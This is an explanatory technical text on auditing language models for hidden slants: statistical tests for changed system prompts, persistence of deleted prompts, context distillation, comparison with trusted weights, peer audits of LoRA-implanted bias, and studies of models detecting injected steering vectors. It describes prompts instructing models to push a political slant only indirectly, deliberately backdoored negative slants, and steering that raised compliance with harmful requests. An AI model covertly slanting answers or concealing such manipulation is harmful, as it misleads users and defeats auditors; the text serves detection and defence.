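An outsider who can't read the prompt can still check whether the answers have changed. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, do this with a statistical test that Levin and colleagues designed to detect whether someone has copied a company's system prompt.

The auditor picks a topic, writes a few open questions about it and collects several answers to each. Later, the auditor collects a second batch of answers to the same questions. A separate model turns every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor averages the embeddings in each batch to get μ₁ and μ₂, and computes their cosine similarity:

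s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (|μ₁| |μ₂|)

The similarity s is 1 if the two averages point in the same direction, and lower if they differ. Two batches from an unchanged model will also differ a little, so the auditor needs to know how low s would normally fall by chance alone. For each question, a program pools both batches and shuffles them into two new groups, then recomputes s. It repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which s is as low as the real value or lower.

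Suppose the real similarity is 0.93 and only 4 of 1,000 shuffles come out at 0.93 or below. The p-value is then 0.004, which is under the 0.05 threshold Kröger and Barkett use to report a change.

For each topic, they asked five questions written by GPT-4o. Each test compared a neutral prompt with a slanted one, or a prompt with itself as a control. In the religious tests, the slanted prompts gave the model one of 20 worldviews. The political tests were meant to be harder, with prompts that made the model sympathetic to a conspiracy theory or political scandal but told it to show this only indirectly. The questions covered general matters such as economic inequality and schools, and never mentioned the theory. For the last test, they took Grok 4's real prompt, added a line about traditional values and rewrote four other lines to favour a conservative Christian view.

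| Change to the prompt | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious worldview | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious worldview | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious worldview | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Hidden political slant | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Hidden political slant | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Hidden political slant | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
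| Edited Grok 4 prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Overall, the test caught 444 of 454 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 controls. Instructing the model to hide the slant did not prevent the test from detecting the change.

It is less clear that the test detected ideology. The neutral prompts described a helpful assistant, while many of the political ones described a person in a close-knit community, and that difference could change the style of an answer on any subject. In the paper's example about abortion, the neutral answer is an outline with headings and bullet points, and the slanted one is a short essay that begins "I believe". A useful control prompt would describe a person in a close-knit community of gardeners. If it produced equally strong detections, the test would mostly be detecting the persona. The Grok result is also narrower than 37 detections suggest, because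 all 37 compare the same two prompts.

The method can flag changes that don't matter. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable difference, as Kröger and Barkett acknowledge. The p-value also doesn't show the direction of a change, so the auditor still has to score the answers for stance.

The method can also miss important changes. If a model was already slanted when the auditor first tested it, there are no earlier, neutral answers for comparison. Averaging could also hide a change. If a model that used to give balanced answers began arguing strongly for the tax half the time and strongly against it the other half, the average embedding might barely move. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to system prompts, so their results don't show how well the method would detect fine-tuning or a new source of search results.

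Regular monitoring needs a stricter significance threshold. An auditor who tests 20 topics a week at 0.05 should expect about one false alarm a week from a model that never changes. Dividing the threshold by 20, to 0.0025, reduces the rate to about one false alarm in 20 weeks.

Other researchers have built cheaper tests that detect changes to a model without focusing on a particular topic. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requested the probabilities of a single token every hour from 189 model services for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, but Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

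Many services don't reveal token probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes in a model without them, by looking for inputs where two possible next tokens are almost tied. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is, makes the output for these inputs very sensitive to small changes in the model. If a change raises one of two tied scores by 0.01, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2% at a temperature of 1, but to 73% at a temperature of 0.01. A few repeated requests can then reveal the change. The team tried the method on 131 services and puts its cost at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods that use only the output.

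Neither alarm identifies the cause, since a new system prompt, a compressed copy of the model or a different graphics card can set off either one. An auditor could run one alarm continuously and use the slower test of political answers whenever it goes off. The auditor also has to monitor the right product. Grok's old instructions reached the bot on X through code that feeds it, so someone monitoring only xAI's API might have seen no change on July 8.

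### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a system prompt restores the model for new conversations, because the prompt never changed the weights. Its effects can survive in other places.

Removing an instruction partway through a conversation leaves the model's earlier replies in the token sequence. If the model has argued for the land value tax in six answers, those answers act as examples for the seventh. Starting a new conversation removes them.

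Some products also carry information from one conversation to the next. *Grok (x.ai) prompt* (phrawzty, 2025), a copy of Grok's April 2025 prompt that a GitHub user posted online, describes a memory that gives the model details of earlier chats. It includes directions for users who want Grok to forget a chat or want to turn the memory off. If the debating site's model had such a memory, old arguments for the tax could reappear in a conversation that never contained the prompt.

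A model's published answers can return through search after the prompt lines behind them are deleted. After xAI deleted the lines behind the MechaHitler posts, some users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it searched the internet and found the MechaHitler meme. Willison records in *xAI* that the company responded by adding a prompt line telling Grok to trust its own knowledge and avoid searching when asked about its identity. The company later extended the line to apply even when users explicitly ask for a search.

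### Training a prompt into the weights

The most lasting effect comes from training on answers that a prompted model wrote. Developers sometimes do this on purpose, in a technique called context distillation. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) introduced it as a way to keep the effect of a long prompt without the prompt taking up context space in every conversation.

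The developer runs the original model with the prompt and records its probabilities for each next token. A copy of the model gets the same text without the prompt, and training adjusts the copy's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the recorded ones. The quantity that training reduces is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

loss = Σ p(t) × ln( p(t) / q(t) )

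Here p(t) is the probability of token t with the prompt, q(t) is the copy's probability without it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose only two words can follow "A land value tax is". With the prompt, the model gives "fair" a probability of 0.8 and "unfair" 0.2. The copy starts at 0.5 for each, so the loss is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. After training moves the copy's probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, the loss is about 0.007, and the copy is more likely to produce "fair" than "unfair" without the prompt.

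Distillation gives only an approximate match because it has to find one set of weights for every question, whereas Goldwaser and colleagues calculated a separate correction for each token.

An operator can do something similar by accident. Suppose the debating site stores its best conversations without the system prompt to save space, then fine-tunes the next version of its model on them. The model learns to give slanted answers to plain questions, and deleting the original prompt no longer removes the slant. The slant might also spread to subjects the prompt never covered, given how far the effects of Graham and colleagues' economics training spread. If the operator keeps the prompt in the training examples, the model may learn to slant its answers only when the prompt is present, but the operator would still have to test it without the prompt.

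### A removal check

To check whether removing a prompt has undone its effects, the operator needs the model's scores from before the prompt was added, or from an untouched copy of the same model. The operator first reads the exact token sequence, because a chat template may have replaced the deleted text with a default prompt. The operator then asks the original questions in a new conversation with memory and search switched off, and turns them back on one at a time, since either could reintroduce the prompt's content.

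Suppose the unsteered score was 60 and the prompt raised it to 82. After deletion, the results might be:

| Test | Score | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation, memory and search off | 61 | The model itself is back to normal |
| New conversation, memory on | 68 | Stored notes carry some of the slant |
| New conversation, search on | 62 | Search results carry little or none |
| Old conversation, continued | 76 | Earlier replies carry much of it |

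Memory, search and a long conversation can each change a score for reasons unrelated to the prompt. So each test needs its own control, such as the same conversation with the model's replies regenerated without the prompt.

The operator should decide before testing how large a remaining shift is acceptable. A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. If about 60% of sampled answers favour the tax, then 1,200 answers before and 1,200 after give a margin of error of roughly 4 points on the difference. A measured difference of 1 point would then rule out a remaining shift of more than about 5 points. With only 100 answers in each batch, the same result could not rule out a shift of 14 points.

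If the score stays high in a new conversation with memory and search off, the next thing to check is whether the model itself has changed. A provider may have updated it, or someone may have trained it on the site's old answers. In that case the operator needs methods for finding changes inside a model, or a copy of the weights from before the training.

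## Detecting and removing a perturbation

If a model's answers remain slanted after the system prompt is deleted, the cause may be a steering vector or a change to the weights, neither of which can be read as text. An engineer with access to the running system can compare it with a clean copy. An outsider who sees only the answers can compare them with those of other models. Researchers have also tried asking the model whether someone has altered its activations.

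### Comparing the system with a trusted copy

A trusted copy is a set of weights that the engineer saved before anyone could have changed them, or downloaded again from the developer. The quickest way to check a model against its trusted copy is to compare their checksums. A checksum is a short number computed from a whole file, and it almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. Converting the weights to another number format also changes the checksum, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering.

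The engineer can then subtract the trusted weights from the suspect ones, matrix by matrix. If someone merged a LoRA adapter into the model, the difference in each affected matrix is BA, apart from rounding. BA has a low rank, perhaps 16 in a matrix with 4,096 rows. Full fine-tuning can leave a difference of much higher rank.

Matching weights don't clear the system, because a steering vector is normally in the program that runs the model, and an unmerged adapter is in a file of its own. The engineer therefore also runs the same tokens through both copies and subtracts one set of activations from the other, as Heyman and Vandeputte did to measure a prompt's effect. The layer where the difference begins, and its pattern over the tokens, suggest the cause:

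| Cause | Main weight files | Where activations start to differ | Pattern at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant steering vector at layer 15 | Same | Layer 15 | The same numbers added at every token |
| Separate adapter | Same | First layer with an adapter | Varies from token to token |
| Merged adapter or full fine-tuning | Different | First altered layer | Varies from token to token |
| Hidden system prompt | Same | First layer | Varies from token to token |

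Different graphics cards can round numbers differently, so the engineer should first run the trusted copy twice on the same hardware as the suspect system and record how much its activations vary. The comparison also has to use the program that serves the public, because a company could show an auditor a clean copy and run another one for its users.

A steering vector can also be part of the weights. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a bias vector in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a study of how models detect steering. A bias vector is a fixed list of numbers that one layer adds to its output on every run, and they describe theirs as equivalent to a steering vector that is always present. An engineer could find it by comparing the weights, but not by searching the program for steering code.

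### Comparing answers with those of other models

Kröger and Barkett's test for changed prompts needs earlier, neutral answers from the same product. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, July 2026) compares a model with its peers instead.

To create models with a known slant, the researchers used LoRA to train three open models that accept images (LLaVA-1.5 7B, Qwen2-VL 7B and InternVL2 8B) to be negative about a target company. They trained a separate version of each model for Uber, Starbucks, Boeing, TikTok and Volkswagen, making 15 in all. Each version learned from 100 pictures of its target with critical answers, mixed with 100 balanced examples on other subjects. Training raised the share of negative answers about the targets from 2–11% to 48–91%. Average negativity about the other four companies changed by no more than two percentage points, so an auditor who asked only about those companies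 would have missed the slant.

The audit gives several models the same image and question and collects ten answers from each. A small language model then groups answers that mean the same thing. The score for each model is

suspicion = confidence × divergence

Confidence is high when the model's answers are similar to one another. It averages two measures, one based on how widely the ten answers spread over the groups and one based on the share in the model's largest group. Divergence measures how far the model's distribution over the groups is from the other models' average distribution. It ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

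Suppose a model gives the same answer to a question about Boeing all ten times, while the other models give that answer 20% of the time and a different one 80%. Its confidence is 1 and its divergence is 0.78, so its suspicion score is 0.78. Liao and colleagues flag scores of 0.6 or higher. If the model instead gave two different answers five times each, its confidence would be just under 0.6, and the audit wouldn't flag it however unusual both answers were. The audit might therefore miss a slant that appears in only half the answers.

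A model's overall score is the average of the highest 5% of its scores. Fifteen models were also trained on neutral descriptions of the same targets, to check that the audit wasn't simply detecting fine-tuning.

| Models | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Trained to be negative | 14 of 15 |
| Trained on neutral descriptions | 2 of 15 |
| Not trained further | 1 of 15 |

The paper also reports a precision of 82.2%, the share of flagged models that had the slant, and a recall of 91.6%, the share of slanted models that the audit flagged. These percentages don't exactly match the counts, since 14 out of 15 is 93.3%. Either way, the audit caught nearly all the slanted models and mostly did not flag models with harmless training.

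The audit's flags would be less reliable in a general search, where presumably fewer than half of the models are slanted. If one model in 100 has an implanted slant and the audit wrongly flags one clean model in 15, about seven out of eight flags will be false. Fifteen clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, but even a low rate matters when slanted models are rare.

A correctly flagged slant doesn't prove that someone tampered with the model. When Liao and colleagues audited six ordinary models on 19 topics, they found 142 high-suspicion cases, and human reviewers confirmed 137 of them. In one, LLaVA-NeXT answered nearly every question about pictures of McDonald's with criticism of its labour practices and the health effects of its food. That could come from ordinary training data. The audit also misses any slant that the models share. All six were moderately negative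 about government surveillance, so none stood out.

This method should expose an optimised image more easily, because such images barely affect models they weren't computed for. Liao and colleagues didn't test any optimised images.

### Training a model to detect steering

A steering vector changes the activations a model uses to compute its answer, so in principle the model could also use those activations to report that someone is steering it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025, revised 2026) trained seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to do this.

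One experiment used LoRA to train a model to detect concept vectors added to its activations. The vector for each of 500 concepts was the model's activations for "Tell me about" followed by the concept, minus the average for 152 ordinary words such as "table". It was added about two-thirds of the way through the layers, at the last token of a question such as "Do you detect any injected thoughts?" The model was trained to say yes and name the concept. Some training examples had no vector or a random vector of the same size, and for those the correct answer was no.

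The test used 121 concepts that were not in the training data. These are the results in percent:

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Concept named after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9 | 95.5 | 71.2 |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8 | 94.8 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 90.8 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7 | 86.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6 | 85.5 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 38.9 |
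| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 | 43.3 | 29.1 |

No trained model raised a false alarm on clean inputs in this test, but with 125 clean trials the true rate could be as high as about 2.4%. A separate check on Gemma at three token positions found false-alarm rates of 4% to 6%. When Gemma was trained with the vector injected only a quarter of the way through the layers, it reported an injection every time, whether there was one or not. The figures for single models also need some care, because another comparison in the paper gives Llama 3 8B a detection rate of 88% at about the same depth as in the main test.

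### Why strength and direction matter

Detection rises suddenly as steering gets stronger. Gemma 2 9B detected 0% of vectors at α = 0.5, 56% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2. Fonseca Rivera and Africa explain this with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Activations vary from one prompt to the next even when nobody steers the model. The covariance matrix Σ records how much they vary in each direction and which directions vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to directions in which activations normally vary little, where a push is easier to detect. In the simplest case, where activations along v vary independently of everything else with a standard deviation of σ, the formula reduces to α|v| / σ, the size of the push divided by the size of the normal variation.

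Suppose |v| is 2 and σ is 1, and a detector reports steering whenever the activations are at least 2.33 standard deviations further along v than expected. Without steering, the detector will still report it 1% of the time because of ordinary variation in the activations.

| α | SNR | Share of steered cases detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 4 | 95% |

Most steered cases fall below the threshold at α = 0.5, but nearly all exceed it by α = 2. The threshold is fixed, so increasing the strength fourfold raises detection about tenfold.

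The formula assumes an ideal detector that knows v and the expected activations for each prompt, and variation that follows a bell curve. Training can give a model only a rough approximation of this detector. In Gemma, the added vectors gradually turned towards a common direction as they passed through the later layers, and the model's report depended on that direction. The vectors' average cosine similarity with it rose from about 0.2 at layer 28, where they were added, to about 0.75 at layer 41.

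A detector that looks for particular directions will miss a perturbation at right angles to them, however strong it is. Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed vectors for the same concepts by other methods and scaled them to the same size. Gemma detected 89% to 96% of the new vectors when their cosine similarity to the training vectors was about 0.8 or more. At 0.70 it detected 64%, and below 0.3 it detected between 0% and 9%. No method fell between 0.29 and 0.70, so the results don't show where detection starts to fail. Part of the failure may come from the training examples, which taught the model to answer no to random vectors.

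The high detection rates may therefore not apply to the debating site. The test concepts were mostly single words such as "violin" and "justice". A vector computed from answers for and against a land value tax could point in an unfamiliar direction, and the trained model might not detect it. However, the paper's comparison gives only detection rates for the unfamiliar vectors, so it isn't clear that those vectors would have changed the answers much.

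### Two warnings about detection training

Training models to report steering didn't help them resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards plausible wrong answers on 150 factual questions. The trained versions gave the targeted wrong answer more often than the originals, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Some of the increase is due to incoherent answers from the original models, which couldn't count as the targeted wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained version stayed fluent.

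They also steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards complying with harmful requests. Without steering, the trained version complied with 23% of them and the original with 1%. At the highest strength, the rates were 55% and 19%, increases of 32 and 18 percentage points. On the log-odds scale, however, the increase was about 1.4 for the trained version and 3.1 for the original, although the original's figure is uncertain because it complied only once in 100 answers without steering. This is better evidence that the training weakened the model's refusals than that it made the model easier to steer.

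The other warning is that the training can reduce general ability. Gemma's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The Qwen models lost less accuracy. An operator would be unlikely to accept Gemma's loss just to detect perturbations, especially since comparing activations with a trusted copy doesn't reduce the model's abilities.

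### What models detect without this training

Some models can detect steering without special training, though not reliably. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) of Anthropic tested the company's own Claude models. Each model was told that a researcher might inject a thought into its activations, then asked whether it detected one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In the examples, the models reported the injection at the start of the answer, before their own words could have revealed it. Anthropic has since replaced both models with more capable ones, so the 20% is not an estimate for its current models.

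Two papers from March 2026 looked for the explanation in open models. Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, found that Gemma 3 27B detected 39% of injections across 500 concepts, with no false alarms. They traced this to two groups of features. One group, the "gates", normally pushes the answer towards "no". The other group, in earlier layers, responds to an injected vector and suppresses the gates, which makes "yes" more likely. When they set the gates back to their unsteered values during steering, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

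The ability to detect an injection comes from the later stages of training. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish a copy from each stage, real detection first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Macar and colleagues also found that their bias vector raised Gemma's detection rate by 75 percentage points on new concepts, still without false alarms. A model can therefore have more of this ability than an ordinary test shows.

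*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested whether Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B could both detect an injected concept and identify it, using 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, but neither identified the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong answers. The models' wrong answers were mostly common, concrete words, but they should have resembled the injected concept if the models had partial information about it.

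The two papers are compatible, because Macar and colleagues also found that detecting an injection and naming it rely on largely separate mechanisms. When an untrained model answers "yes, something about apples", it may therefore be right that there was an injection, but its answer may be useless for identifying the subject.

Even a "yes" can mislead, because steering can also make a model say "yes" to unrelated questions. At one layer and strength, it made Qwen claim in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald found a higher rate at that layer when the question was whether Qwen itself had received an injection, but at many other layers Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received one. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the whole increase in "yes" answers in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to a general bias that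 also affects questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" One way to avoid this bias is to ask where the injection is. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) added a vector at one of ten positions in the text, and all three models it tested located it more often than the 10% expected by chance, which a bias towards "yes" can't explain.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models can tell a steering vector from a prompt. It added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without any direct edit to the activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even after instructions that explained the difference. They seem to respond to an unusual state whatever its cause. If the debating site's model reports an injected thought about taxes, the engineer should check the system prompt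 as well as the steering code.

### Reporting a prompt compared with reporting a vector

A model can report a system prompt much more easily than a vector, because the prompt's words are in the token sequence and attention can retrieve them. Models that detected a vector without being trained to do so usually failed to name its subject.

However, the operator can tell the model to keep its prompt secret, and a model that obeys gives the user no more information than a steered one. A model that recites its prompt may also make errors, so a user can't rely on the model's report in either case.

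A prompt can also make it harder for a model to detect an injected vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa gave Gemma a system message about one concept while injecting another. Gemma reported correctly in 70% of trials, compared with 89% when the question itself suggested the wrong concept.

### Removing vectors, adapters and weight changes

In the steering formula h′ = h + αv, setting α to 0 leaves h unchanged, so the operator can switch a vector off exactly and at once. But in a conversation already under way, the effects of steering remain in the keys and values of earlier tokens, which the program normally stores to avoid recomputing them. Lederman and Mahowald tested something similar by steering Qwen while it read the question and stopping before it answered. Qwen detected the injection almost as often as with continued steering, although it mentioned the concept much less when the steering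 was applied at later layers. The operator should therefore start a new conversation after switching off the vector, as after deleting a prompt.

An adapter in a separate file is equally easy to remove. The program uses

W′ = W + sBA

where s is the adapter's scale, and at s = 0 the original weights W are back in use. Turning the scale down only part of the way is unpredictable. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa reduced it to 0.9 on Gemma, the model still detected every vector. At 0.5 it detected 43%. Only at 0 did the trained ability disappear and the maths score return to 82.8%. An operator who wants a slant gone should unload the adapter completely.

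After merging, the model contains only the sum W + BA. Subtracting BA requires the adapter file and may not restore the original weights exactly, because computers round stored numbers. Suppose a program keeps three significant digits, the original weight is 9.96, and the adapter adds 0.07. The sum of 10.03 is rounded to 10.0, and subtracting 0.07 leaves 9.93. Such errors are usually small, but a saved copy of the original weights avoids them. Reversing full fine-tuning requires such a copy or a record of every change.

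Retraining the model to counteract the slant is a poor substitute for restoring the original weights, because even training on balanced answers can shift the model, as Graham and colleagues found. Customers of a commercial tuning service usually can't restore the weights themselves and have to switch back to the provider's untuned model, if it is still available.

An engineer with a trusted copy of the model can check that a perturbation is gone more precisely than someone who deletes a prompt and scores the answers. If the weights match and the activations for the same tokens agree to within rounding, both models will give the same next-token probabilities for those tokens. A few varied inputs are enough to show that no constant vector or adapter is active. A change that acts only on certain inputs could still go undetected unless the engineer also inspects the program.

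Suppose the debating site hires a contractor to make its model favour the land value tax, and later wants a neutral model. If the contractor added a vector in the program and told the site, an engineer can remove it in a minute. If the contractor merged an adapter into a public model, the site can download the original again. If the contractor trained private weights and kept no earlier copy, the site can't recover the old model. If the contractor never mentioned a change, the site will probably keep even the simplest vector until someone compares the model with the original. The site can avoid most of these problems by keeping the original weights and their checksums, and by recording every vector, adapter and training run before deployment.
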